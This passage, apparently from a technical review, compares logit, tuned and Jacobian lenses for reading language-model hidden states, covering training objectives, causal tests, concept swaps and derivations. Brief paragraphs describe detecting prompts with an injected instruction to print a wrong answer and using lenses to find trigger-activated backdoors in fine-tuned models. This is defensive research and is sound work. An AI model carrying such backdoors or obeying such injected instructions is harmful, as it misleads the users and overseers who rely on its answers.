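The loss compares the lens's prediction with the model's own, even when the model is wrong. Suppose a model always answers that spiders have six legs. A translator trained on the true next token could learn to turn the state for "spider" into "eight", so the readout would show an answer that the model never gives. Hewitt and Liang raised the same worry about probes. When the target is the model's output, correcting the model's mistakes does not reduce the loss.

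With this target, the translator can still reach the model's answer at an earlier layer than the model does. If a single matrix can compute from the layer-10 state what the model computes by layer 30, doing so lowers the loss.

### Fitting the map by regression

Around the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, proposed a simpler version. They ran the 48-layer GPT-2 on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and took the states at one random position in each. Linear regression then gave, for each layer, the matrix $A$ that minimises

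$$\sum_s \|A\,h_\ell^{(s)} - h_L^{(s)}\|^2,$$

where $s$ runs over the sentences. The method matches the last state instead of the output probabilities, and it needs far less compute than gradient descent. It has no constant term, although a coordinate that hardly varies between texts can do the same job.

In the early layers, the top token after this map matched the model's own top token in 28 to 45 per cent of cases. Up to layer 44, the match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher with the map than without it. The gain was even clearer in BERT. For 50 news sentences, an annotator judged whether the top five tokens at each layer fitted the sentence grammatically. With the map, 85.4 per cent did, compared with 52.8 per cent without it.

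Yom Din and colleagues' conclusion that early states often come close to the final prediction is only partly justified, because the map itself adds information. For example, the input to the first layer contains only the current token and its position, so a map applied there can succeed only by learning which tokens tend to follow which. Some of this knowledge probably contributes to the scores at the next few layers too.

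The maps also work on kinds of text they were not fitted to. When the team swapped maps fitted to Wikipedia with maps fitted to news articles, GPT-2's scores fell by 5.5 and 8 per cent on average, and BERT's barely changed.

### What the translators improved

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Its perplexity was consistently lower than the logit lens's and varied less between independently trained models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave readable predictions from much earlier layers than the logit lens did, and its marginal bias was far smaller.

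Training minimises the average KL divergence, which sets an upper limit on the marginal bias. The lower bias is therefore not independent evidence that the lens decodes the state well.

Transfer between layers is more informative, because training does not optimize for it. In the test on Pythia 12B described earlier, translators worked almost as well on neighbouring layers as on their own. So they seem to follow coordinates that change gradually through the network, rather than quirks of a single layer.

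Translators also transfer to fine-tuned versions of a model. Researchers trained one set on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, and tested both sets on Vicuna. On general web text, the LLaMA translators raised the KL divergence from the model's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte compared with Vicuna's own. On chat conversations, the two sets did not differ significantly. A researcher can therefore often reuse existing translators after fine-tuning, at least when the fine-tuning is as light as Vicuna's.

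### Does the model use the same directions?

A trained readout can forecast the output from features that the model itself ignores. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that matter most to the lens and then removes them from the model. For a function $f$ from states to predictions, the influence of a direction $v$ is

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\big],$$

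where $r(h, v)$ sets the state's component along $v$ to its average over the dataset. Using the average instead of zero avoids removing a constant that the model depends on. The method finds the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a strong effect on the lens and a weak one on the model. But even directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model uses some information that the lens leaves out.

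In a second test, the team checked whether the lens's prediction and the model's also change in the same way when a layer's state is altered. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the state's components along them with those from another text. The changes in the two predictions agreed better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

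These two tests give good reason to think that the tuned lens relies on features that matter to the model, but they do not show that its words name those features. Suppose a state contains a direction for Mars, which the model uses to answer "red", and the lens translates that direction straight into "red". Removing the direction would disturb both the model's answer and the lens's output, so the lens would pass both tests without ever listing "Mars".

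### Skipping the intermediate step

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* objects to the tuned lens mainly on the grounds that its training objective is correlational rather than causal, and reports that the lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* repeats the criticism.

Minimizing the loss pushes a translator to skip intermediate concepts, except to the extent that they are also likely next words. Suppose the model is about to answer "red" and gives the intermediate concept "Mars" almost no probability. A lens that matched the output perfectly would have a loss of zero. If it instead gave "Mars" a probability of one half, it would have to halve the probability of everything else, which would raise the loss to almost exactly one bit.

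Gurnee and colleagues recorded how often the known intermediate concept reached the top $k$ tokens at any layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They combined the results for different values of $k$ into one score, which is 1 if the concept always ranks first. The tuned lens scored lowest overall and close to zero on two of the six prompt sets, which tested associations and the planning of rhymes. In those sets, the team read the state at a full stop and at a line break, where the next token has little to do with the concept. A lens trained to predict the next token was bound to do badly there, so these two results reflect its training objective more than how well it was fitted.

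The concepts "Mars", "big" and "nine" still appeared in some layers, but ranked below words that were better forecasts. A researcher who already suspects a concept might find it by comparing its rank with those of similar words, but would probably miss it by reading only the top few entries.

The early answers themselves are also hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens infers what kind of token comes next and then shows the most likely token of that kind. An affine map can go further by adding up separate clues. Suppose an early state records that the question asks for a colour and that it concerns Mars, but the model has not yet combined the two. The translator might assign these scores:

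| Token | From "asks for a colour" | From "about Mars" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| blue | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| rover | 0 | 2 | 2 |

"Red" gets about 84 per cent of the probability among these three tokens, even though no layer has yet retrieved the colour of Mars, because the translator performs that last step itself. When the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the model's depth, it may have decoded an answer the model had already reached or produced the answer from such clues. The readout alone is not enough to tell which happened.

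### What the early translators learn

In the lowest third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's advantage comes almost entirely from the constant, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens "is ignoring the input" at these depths. Strictly, this shows only that almost none of the improvement depends on the input. The lens still uses the state, so its word lists can differ between prompts. But if the constant is much longer than the state, the sum hardly depends on the state after normalisation, and every prompt gives nearly the same list.

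The constant still improves the forecast because it moves the readout towards the model's average output. This same average can make frequent words look like the model's early guesses. A researcher could easily mistake the lower KL divergence in these layers for evidence of early content.

A matrix can recover useful information from at least some early states. Yom Din and colleagues' maps for GPT-2 have no constant term, yet they matched the model's top token in 28 per cent of cases, more than a readout that always showed one common token could have. The difference from the tuned-lens results may come partly from the models and partly from the method. Regression finds the best matrix for its data directly, while the standard tuned-lens recipe starts from the identity and penalises departures from it. In a layer where the matrix brings only a small gain, most of the tuned lens's improvement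 may therefore come from the constant, even if a better matrix exists. Fitting both kinds of map to the same early layers of one model would help separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

### A fault or a different task?

Whether skipping ahead is a fault depends on what the readout is for. Yom Din and colleagues used their maps for early exit, which saves computation by stopping at a middle layer once the prediction there is confident enough. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model or the map computed the answer. On a 24-layer GPT-2, with a target of 95 per cent agreement with the full model, early exit saved 3.3 layers on average with the map and 1.4 without it.

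The tuned lens's predictions can also reveal unusual inputs. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine datasets, with and without an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. They trained standard outlier detectors on the tuned lens's predictions for normal prompts only. These detectors separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly on five datasets. Detectors that used logit-lens predictions did worse on most tasks. However, a simple measure of how unusual the middle layer's state was, computed without decoding the state into words, did equally well on those five datasets. The tuned lens clearly beat this measure on only one of the nine.

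Another experiment shows that the tuned lens does not always copy the final output. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt had used the logit lens to study prompts that contain wrongly labelled examples, and found that predictions from earlier layers were often more accurate than the final ones. The logit lens reads BLOOM and GPT-Neo too poorly for their method to work on those models. With the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, where accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. The translators were trained on ordinary text, where early states usually lead to predictable outputs. On these prompts the later layers changed the prediction in a less usual way, and the lens showed the earlier answer instead of the final one.

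The best evidence that the tuned lens shows what a model is computing comes from Oskin's prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", where a learned map showed words related to the answer six layers earlier than the raw lens did. Oskin reads "opposite" at layer 5 as a sign that the model is looking for an antonym of "best". That may be right, but the word lists fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the lens is only forecasting the next word. At layer 3, "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration" rank above "worst", and at layer 5, "exact" and "last" appear with "opposite". Nearly all of these words could follow "it was the", so a next-word forecast might include them too. "Worst" ranks first only in layers 9 to 11, which the raw lens can already read. Oskin's example does show that a learned map makes the middle layers readable, but a prompt whose intermediate step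 was an unlikely next word would better test what those layers compute.

### Uses that the translator does not help

For some purposes, the correction makes the readout less useful. Billa used both lenses to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the state to make the model favour a chosen answer. The vector was the difference between the average state on prompts with that answer and the average on other prompts. For each kind of prompt, Billa picked the layer of Gemma-2-2B where each lens was most accurate and compared the effect of steering there with the effect at the best layer.

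| Kind of prompt | Layer chosen by raw lens (% of best effect) | Layer chosen by tuned lens (% of best effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 100 | 8 |
| Arithmetic | 100 | −2 |
| Sequence | 100 | 47 |
| Word transformation | 99.7 | 88 |
| Geography | 0.1 | 100 |

The raw lens gave good choices for four of the five kinds. Billa's explanation is that steering works where a concept already lines up with the model's output weights, which is what the raw lens measures. The tuned lens also finds concepts in layers before they line up with those weights. The comparison covers one model, and only three analogy prompts and four word-transformation prompts had the chosen answer, so the individual percentages are rough.

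The model's output can also be a poor training target. *LatentLens* (2026) applied the tuned lens to models that process images, at the positions that hold pieces of the image. The tuned lens gave a larger share of interpretable readouts than the logit lens in only one of four combinations of language model and image encoder, by 1.8 percentage points, and a smaller share in the other three. A likely reason is that these models rarely have to predict a meaningful next word in the middle of an image, so their output there is of little use for training the translator.

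A translator is an affine map, so it cannot reproduce the nonlinear computation in later layers. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses translators to estimate how much an attention head contributes to an answer. If a head writes the vector $o$ at layer $\ell$, the translator's matrix for that layer is $A_\ell$, and the answer's row in the unembedding is $w$, then the head's corrected score is $w \cdot A_\ell o$, apart from a constant. This allows for drift between the head's layer and the last one. But some heads write information that points towards the answer only after a later feed-forward network transforms it, and these heads score low with or without the translator.

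## Does the Jacobian lens repair the readout?

Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens multiplies each state by a matrix before applying the final normalisation and the unembedding. The tuned lens's matrix is trained to match the model's output, while the Jacobian lens gets its matrix by averaging the derivatives of the model's later layers. In the tests so far, the Jacobian lens finds intermediate concepts better than the other two lenses. But it is usually worse at predicting the next token, and its readouts of early layers are still mostly noise.

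### From one derivative to a lens

A small change to the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the last state at that position and, through attention, at later positions too. The Jacobian matrix $\partial h_{L,t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$ records this effect. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of the last state at position $t'$ for each unit of change in coordinate $j$ of the earlier state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the lens as

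$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

The logit lens is the case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$. At the position itself, where $t' = t$, the derivative splits into

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

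The identity term appears because the residual stream carries the state forward unchanged, and the sum is the response of the later layers. The logit lens omits that response, along with every effect on later positions. The omission matters little near the end of the network, where few layers remain.

A derivative from a single text mixes what the model could say about a concept with what it happens to do with that concept there. Suppose the direction for "spider" raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every text, because the model could always name the animal. In each of ten kinds of text, it also raises a different word by 3, such as "eight" in a question about legs or "silk" in a question about webs. Averaged over all ten, the score of "spider" still rises by 1, while the score of each other word rises by only 0.3. Gurnee and colleagues average over texts for this reason, to find the words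 that a state generally disposes the model to say, now or later.

The Jacobian lens was computed from 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text similar to the model's training data. This is about 1/500 of the text used in the standard recipe for the tuned lens, but each sequence takes more computation. A backward pass, the calculation that gives gradients in training, yields only one row of the matrix. A model with 4,096-entry states therefore needs 4,096 backward passes per sequence, although software can run many together. Once the matrix is computed, reading a state takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

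The published code differs slightly from the formula. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the code sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and skips the first 16 positions of each sequence because they act as attention sinks. If every pair of positions counts equally, summing instead of averaging only multiplies $J_\ell$ by a constant, which the final normalisation removes.

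### What the derivative leaves out

In the toy model, one lower layer stored "spider" as (−1, 5, 1), with the first two coordinates swapped. If the next layers swap them back, every derivative is the matrix that swaps these coordinates. The Jacobian lens then recovers (5, −1, 1) and lists "spider" first. A tuned lens could do the same.

Now suppose the remaining layers add (−6, 6, 0) to every state, which makes the model answer "eight". A constant has a derivative of zero, so $J_\ell$ stays the same and the lens still lists "spider". A tuned lens could learn the constant and would then list "eight". In this example, the Jacobian lens therefore describes the content of the intermediate state better than the tuned lens does, but is worse at predicting the model's answer.

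The same property means that the lens does not restore the missing constant that Belrose and colleagues identified. If $f$ is the function that the later layers compute and $\mu$ is the average state, the usual first-order approximation is

$$f(h) \approx f(\mu) + J(h - \mu) = Jh + \big(f(\mu) - J\mu\big).$$

The lens keeps $Jh$ and drops the term in brackets, which is the same for every text. It corrects drift in directions but not the offset. The final normalisation still applies a gain fitted to last-layer states and, in LayerNorm models, adds the same fixed scores to every readout.

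### Finding concepts the model does not say

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, which covered associations, two-step questions, translation, the order of arithmetic operations, rhyme planning and typing errors. Each intermediate concept had a single-token name, and the team looked for it at one chosen position per prompt.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens by a small margin on associations and two-step questions and by a large margin on the other four.

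The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens varied by prompt. On the question about Mars, it mainly added an earlier step, "color", before the "Mars" and "red" that the logit lens also showed. The advantage was much larger when the model read the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein or a face drawn in text characters. On those inputs, the logit lens gave mostly noise at every depth, while the Jacobian lens gave a coherent series of concepts.

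The result is similar for Gemma 3 4B on the spider prompt. *J-Space* reports that "spiders" enters the Jacobian lens's list at layer 21 of 34 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, whereas the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. This is one prompt, chosen as an illustration, but the result comes from outside Anthropic and uses an open model that anyone can inspect.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that some of the Jacobian lens's top tokens make no sense to them, even in the middle layers. They don't know whether these tokens are noise from the averaging, fragments of concepts with no single-token name, or real content that they fail to recognise.

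### Removing and swapping directions

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token, so researchers can change a state along it and see how the output changes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on two-step questions by setting the state's component along the intermediate concept's direction to zero. This changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, with the Jacobian lens's directions as with those of the other two lenses.

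The ablation result partly follows from the method. The Jacobian lens picks directions by their average effect on the last layers, so removing them should have a large effect. A large change in the output also doesn't show that a direction represents the concept named by its token.

Swaps test the meaning more directly. Let $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ hold the directions of a source token and a target token. The method reads the state's coordinates on the two directions, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and exchanges them:

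$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two entries. If the coordinates are 4 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap subtracts 3.5 times the "spider" direction and adds 3.5 times the "ant" direction. The rest of the state stays the same.

On 50 two-step factual questions, the team used Jacobian lens directions to replace the intermediate concept with another from the same category. The model's top answer changed to the one that fits the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Directions from the logit lens and the tuned lens succeeded less often on all three models. Barez and colleagues describe those two lenses as largely useless for interventions, but the comparison supports only the weaker claim that their directions work less well.

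A swap could also succeed just by inserting part of the answer. If the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "eight", exchanging "spider" for "ant" might insert some of the direction for "six". To check, the team swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, which is hard to explain if it only inserts the answer.

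Another check used concept vectors built without the lens. For each intermediate concept, the team averaged the states from prompts that imply it in different ways and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split each vector into a sum of up to 25 Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the team also held the concept's coordinates on the lens directions at their original values. The lens therefore finds a small part of the representation that strongly affects the answers to these questions.

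Results were weaker when the same swap was used for many kinds of question, such as exchanging "France" for "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents. Across 16 such kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

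A word near the top of the list may also play no part in the model's current task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates whether the task was to continue the text or to name a famous author who wrote in that language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer in the author task from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but in the continuation task the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Eight passages gave the same pattern.

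### Forecasting the next token

The Jacobian lens predicts the model's output poorly, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as a feature because the lens is not meant for prediction. Its construction suggests several causes: it drops the constant that later layers add, it mixes effects on the present position with effects on later ones, and the version for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the penultimate layer.

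| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction before the final normalisation | None | Trained matrix and constant | Average derivative |
| Text needed to fit it | None | About 66 million tokens (standard recipe) | 128,000 tokens |
| Intermediate concepts, Sonnet 4.5 | Second | Worst | Best |
| Next-token forecast, Sonnet 4.5 | Second through most layers | Best | Worst through most layers |
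| Effect of removing a concept's direction, two-step questions | About half the Jacobian lens's | About half the Jacobian lens's | Largest |

The logit lens is still reasonable for a quick look at the upper layers, where Gurnee and colleagues say it captures much of the same content as the Jacobian lens. They also found it very useful in practice.

### Where the lenses agree

The layer numbers in these results are percentages of depth, so "layer 38" is 38 per cent of the way through the network. Anthropic has not said how many layers Sonnet 4.5 has, and the team reports 25 evenly spaced layers on a scale from 0 to 100. These layers are about 4 points apart, so a boundary reported at 38 could lie anywhere between roughly 33 and 38.

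In the first 33 per cent of the model's layers, the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses almost never have the same top token. From about 38 to 58 per cent of the way through, the Jacobian lens's directions quickly become more similar to the logit lens's, but the two lenses' word lists still differ greatly. This is the range where the Jacobian lens most often finds concepts that the logit lens misses. From about 62 to 92 per cent, the Jacobian and logit lenses' lists converge, while the tuned lens's list still differs from both, probably because it already shows the final answer. In the last few layers, all three lenses show the model's next token.

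The lenses could agree on a wrong readout, because they share the same unembedding and final normalisation. Their disagreement in the first third of the layers is more informative, because at most one of the three different word lists can describe the state well, and there is little sign that any of them does.

### Is the early noise in the model or in the lens?

The Jacobian lens finds almost nothing in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations and do not choose between them. Early layers may contain no concepts the model could put into words, because it is still processing basic features of the text. Or they may contain such concepts in a form the lens cannot read, because the average derivative has to cover many layers.

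One experiment suggests that the model itself changes at about this depth. The team replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and measured where the state lay on the line between its values for the two unmixed names. In early layers, the state moved smoothly as the mixture changed. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

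This measurement does not use the lens, so it is independent evidence that the boundary is not just an artifact of the lens. It doesn't show that earlier layers lack nameable concepts, because a state can contain a concept before the model settles on one reading of an ambiguous input. With unmixed names, the country appeared in the lens output after only a few layers, so the lens can detect at least some content there. But the country is the word the model has just read, which is much easier to find than an inferred concept.

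### Is the average derivative a regression?

Yan and colleagues prove that the average derivative equals $W^*$, the matrix of the best affine readout, when the states are normally distributed. They treat the average of the present and later final states as a function $f$ of one state $h$. If $p$ is the probability density of the states, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,\nabla \log p(h)^\top\big],$$

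provided that $f$ is smooth and does not grow too fast. For a normal distribution, $\nabla \log p(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Substituting this turns the right-hand side into $\text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$, which is $W^*$.

For other distributions, let $r(h)$ be the gap between the true $\nabla \log p(h)$ and its value for a normal distribution. The difference between the best slope and the average derivative is then

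$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}[f(h)])\,r(h)^\top\big].$$

In Qwen3-8B, this difference shrank towards the last layer, and so did the nonlinear error that remains even with the best affine map. Yan and colleagues think this explains why the lens fails in early layers. Their explanation supports the view that at least part of the early noise comes from the lens.

The formula for the total error needs a correction. It adds the squared size of the matrix difference, $\|W^* - J\|_F^2$, to the nonlinear error, but an error in one column of the matrix matters more if the corresponding coordinate varies a lot. With the best constant added, the extra error is $\text{tr}\big[(W^*-J)\,\Sigma\,(W^*-J)^\top\big]$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the states. This equals $\|W^* - J\|_F^2$ only if every coordinate has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated, and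 states with outlier dimensions are far from meeting that condition.

Regression and the Jacobian can also differ because later states depend on many positions, not only on $h$. Suppose a later state is $y = h + z$, where $z$ is the state at another position, and the text always makes $z$ equal to $h$. Regressing $y$ on $h$ alone gives a slope of 2, because $h$ also predicts what $z$ contributes. The derivative with respect to $h$ is 1, because it holds $z$ fixed. The slope and the derivative would differ even if $h$ were normally distributed, so the theorem does not undermine Gurnee and colleagues' claim that their lens measures causes while a trained lens measures correlations.

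### Keeping only the strongest effects

The average includes every pair of positions, but their derivatives vary enormously in size. Yan and colleagues measured the squared norm of each pair's derivative, which they call the pair's energy, and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total. Some of these high-energy pairs link a position to itself or its close neighbours. The others involve a few positions that either influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones.

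They then rebuilt the lens from only the selected pairs, using 200 text samples, and tested it on the same six kinds of prompt. The score is the number of combinations of layer and position where the intermediate concept reaches the top ten.

| Pairs used in the average | All six sets | Two-step questions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 16.58 | 40.07 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.60 | 15.58 | 38.53 |
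| Strongest 20% | 22.14 | 16.35 | 48.40 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.00 | 15.78 | 47.38 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 | 13.26 | 31.56 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 13.28 | 33.61 |
| Later positions only | 15.02 | 16.75 | 30.44 |

Keeping the strongest 10 or 20 per cent raised the overall score by about 18 per cent. The score on two-step questions, the most direct test of hidden reasoning, did not improve. The overall score can also rise when a concept appears in more places, even if the lens doesn't find the concept on any additional prompt. The gain is promising but not yet a reason to change the standard recipe, because the authors describe the work as unfinished and it covers only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

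In the last two rows, a lens that leaves out all effects on later positions keeps most of the original score, and so does one that uses only those effects. Gurnee and colleagues also found similar results on Sonnet 4.5 when they changed which positions counted, used medians instead of means, or held the attention weights fixed, though fixing the weights sometimes made the directions' causal effects stronger. Their lens beat the other two with as few as 10 prompts, so its advantage on that model does not depend on fine details of the average.

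### Which directions survive the average?

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to the regression account because transformer states are far from normally distributed. They cite massive activations and outlier dimensions as evidence. Yan and colleagues' formula allows for non-normal states, so the objection concerns how close the average derivative comes to the best slope, not the derivation.

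Ostrow and colleagues ask instead which directions the averaging favours. An average of matrices need not resemble any of them, and in four open language models the strengths with which the average matrix amplifies its main directions looked unlike those of the individual matrices. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they write the size of the average response as

$$\|J v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

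The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect in single cases. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ measures how closely the effects on different later positions align in direction, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ does the same for different texts. Both coherences range from 0 to 1.

The Jacobian lens favours concepts with a steady effect and suppresses those whose effect depends on the rest of the prompt, so it could miss content that the model relies on heavily. For example, a direction with an effect of size 1 that is the same in every text has an average response of 1. Another direction may have an effect of size 3 that points one way in 60 per cent of texts and the opposite way in the rest. Its context coherence is 0.2, so its average response is only 0.6, even though its effect is three times as large in every text.

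This could also explain the noise in early-layer readouts. If later layers use early features in ways that depend strongly on context, those effects cancel in the average, and the lens shows little even though the states contain a lot of useful information. Nobody has yet measured how much of the noise arises this way.

The team tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained on an artificial task. The models had to track three hidden variables, each moving around a ring, from tokens that only sometimes revealed them. In one version, the variables differed in how long they kept their state, and the lens ranked them in the predicted order, with the most persistent first. In another, the variables moved at different speeds, so their effects on successive positions cancelled to different degrees. The predicted order appeared again, in every training run at one layer and in all but one run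 at the other.

When the team varied the dependence on context, the order still matched the prediction, but the measurements were noisier and the differences in context coherence were smaller than the theory implied. The experiments support using the formula on simple models but do not establish which concepts it suppresses in a large language model.

Ostrow and colleagues also use the theory to explain why "orange" appeared in the lens when Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence. They reason that the instruction stays relevant throughout the text, so its effect should be coherent. That is plausible, but lag coherence describes how one change to a state affects later positions, not how long a concept stays active. A concept could appear in only one state and still have the same effect on every later position.

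A proposed variant, the ω-J-lens, is meant to find information that changes quickly, such as grammar. It weights the effect at distance $\tau$ by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging. Setting $\omega$ to zero gives the ordinary average over later positions, while other values favour effects that alternate at a matching rate. These lenses picked out the expected variables in the artificial task, but their inventors have not tested them on language.

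### A test on GPT-2

An independent experimenter compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 Small and Medium, and the logit lens did better at almost every layer. The main test measured the median rank each lens gave to the model's own top next token across 60 new prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. Its median ranks were in the thousands in early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's were between 1 and 43 at every layer. In GPT-2 Medium, the Jacobian lens was reported to do better at only one of 23 layers, where both median ranks were about 220.

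The implementation passed two checks. It reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced $J_\ell$, and its derivatives matched direct measurements of small changes to the network. The first fit used only 30 sequences, but increasing the number to 150 hardly changed the result.

Leaving early positions out of the fit helped a great deal. Skipping the first 16 lowered the average of the median ranks in the early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and skipping the first 32 lowered it to 408, but the logit lens still did far better. The change shows that a few unusual positions can badly distort the average, which is a reason for caution about selecting pairs of positions only by the size of their derivatives.

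Both readouts also include fixed token scores, $W_U\beta$, from the final LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Small, these scores had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Subtracting them at the first layer tested worsened the correct token's median rank from 43 to 910 in the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 in the Jacobian lens. A random ordering of the 50,257-token vocabulary would give a median rank of about 25,000, so the Jacobian lens did worse than chance without these scores. Their bias toward common words had hidden how poorly the rest of the Jacobian readout predicted the next token. The Jacobian lens still performed worse than the logit lens at every layer after the subtraction.

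One variant, which set all but the largest 1 per cent of the matrix's entries to zero, seemed to reverse the result, with the Jacobian lens doing better at 7 of 11 layers. But across the 60 prompts, its top token was always one of nine, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries came from two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. The lens had scored well by ranking common tokens highly whatever the prompt, which is why the top tokens need checking as well as the ranks.

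These results do not contradict Gurnee and colleagues' main finding. The experimenter tested how well the lens predicts the next token, the task on which the original work also found it performed worst, and did not test whether it can detect an intermediate concept that the model doesn't output. The experiment also used GPT-2, on which the logit lens works unusually well.

The experimenter also scored the tokens one to five positions ahead, which should suit the Jacobian lens better because it averages over later positions. It still scored lower, by about 8 to 9 nats of log probability at every distance in GPT-2 Small and by 5 to 7 nats in GPT-2 Medium. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) This is harder to reconcile with the idea that the lens shows what a model will say later. But a model can be disposed to say a word at some point without predicting that it comes three tokens from now, and log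 probabilities also penalise a readout for lacking the right constant. The gap was smaller in the larger model, but two models are too few to show a trend. Whether the Jacobian lens finds intermediate concepts in models this small remains untested.

### Sorting states before averaging

The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, addresses the problem that one average mixes very different situations. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes how it works. The method sorts each layer's states into eight clusters of similar states and computes an average derivative for each cluster. It then combines the eight matrices into one,

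$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i},$$

with weights that can be negative. A modified backward pass also keeps noise from building up through the normalisations and feed-forward networks. Reading a state costs no more than with the original lens.

The method fits its weights to questions with known intermediate steps. For example, when the question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the weights are chosen so that the readout shows "heart". The method therefore loses one advantage of the original lens, which needs no labelled examples. Fitting the weights this way also makes success on similar questions weaker evidence, although eight weights per layer leave little room for memorising particular answers.

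A better test uses a task that the weights were not fitted to. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* looked for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, in fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers subtracted the original model's weights from the fine-tuned ones, extracted the main directions of the difference and read these with each lens. They checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked.

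The Jacobian lens gave a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely gave a better rank once the team combined the layers, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers. This may be because the average matrix amplifies a few output directions so strongly that many different inputs produce similar word lists. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and the Jacobian lens in 11. Both lenses gave mixed results when the team read differences between the two models' states instead of differences between their weights.

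## How can one tell a fact about the model from an artefact of the readout?

A lens might list "Spain" at a middle layer while a model works out the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. The model may have identified the country, or the lens may just tend to list countries. To tell which, a researcher can compare "Spain" with a matched control word, take readouts from shuffled prompts or an untrained model, try a second lens, and then change the model's state and see whether its answer changes. It makes sense to run the checks in that order because the early ones take the least work.

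### A matched control word

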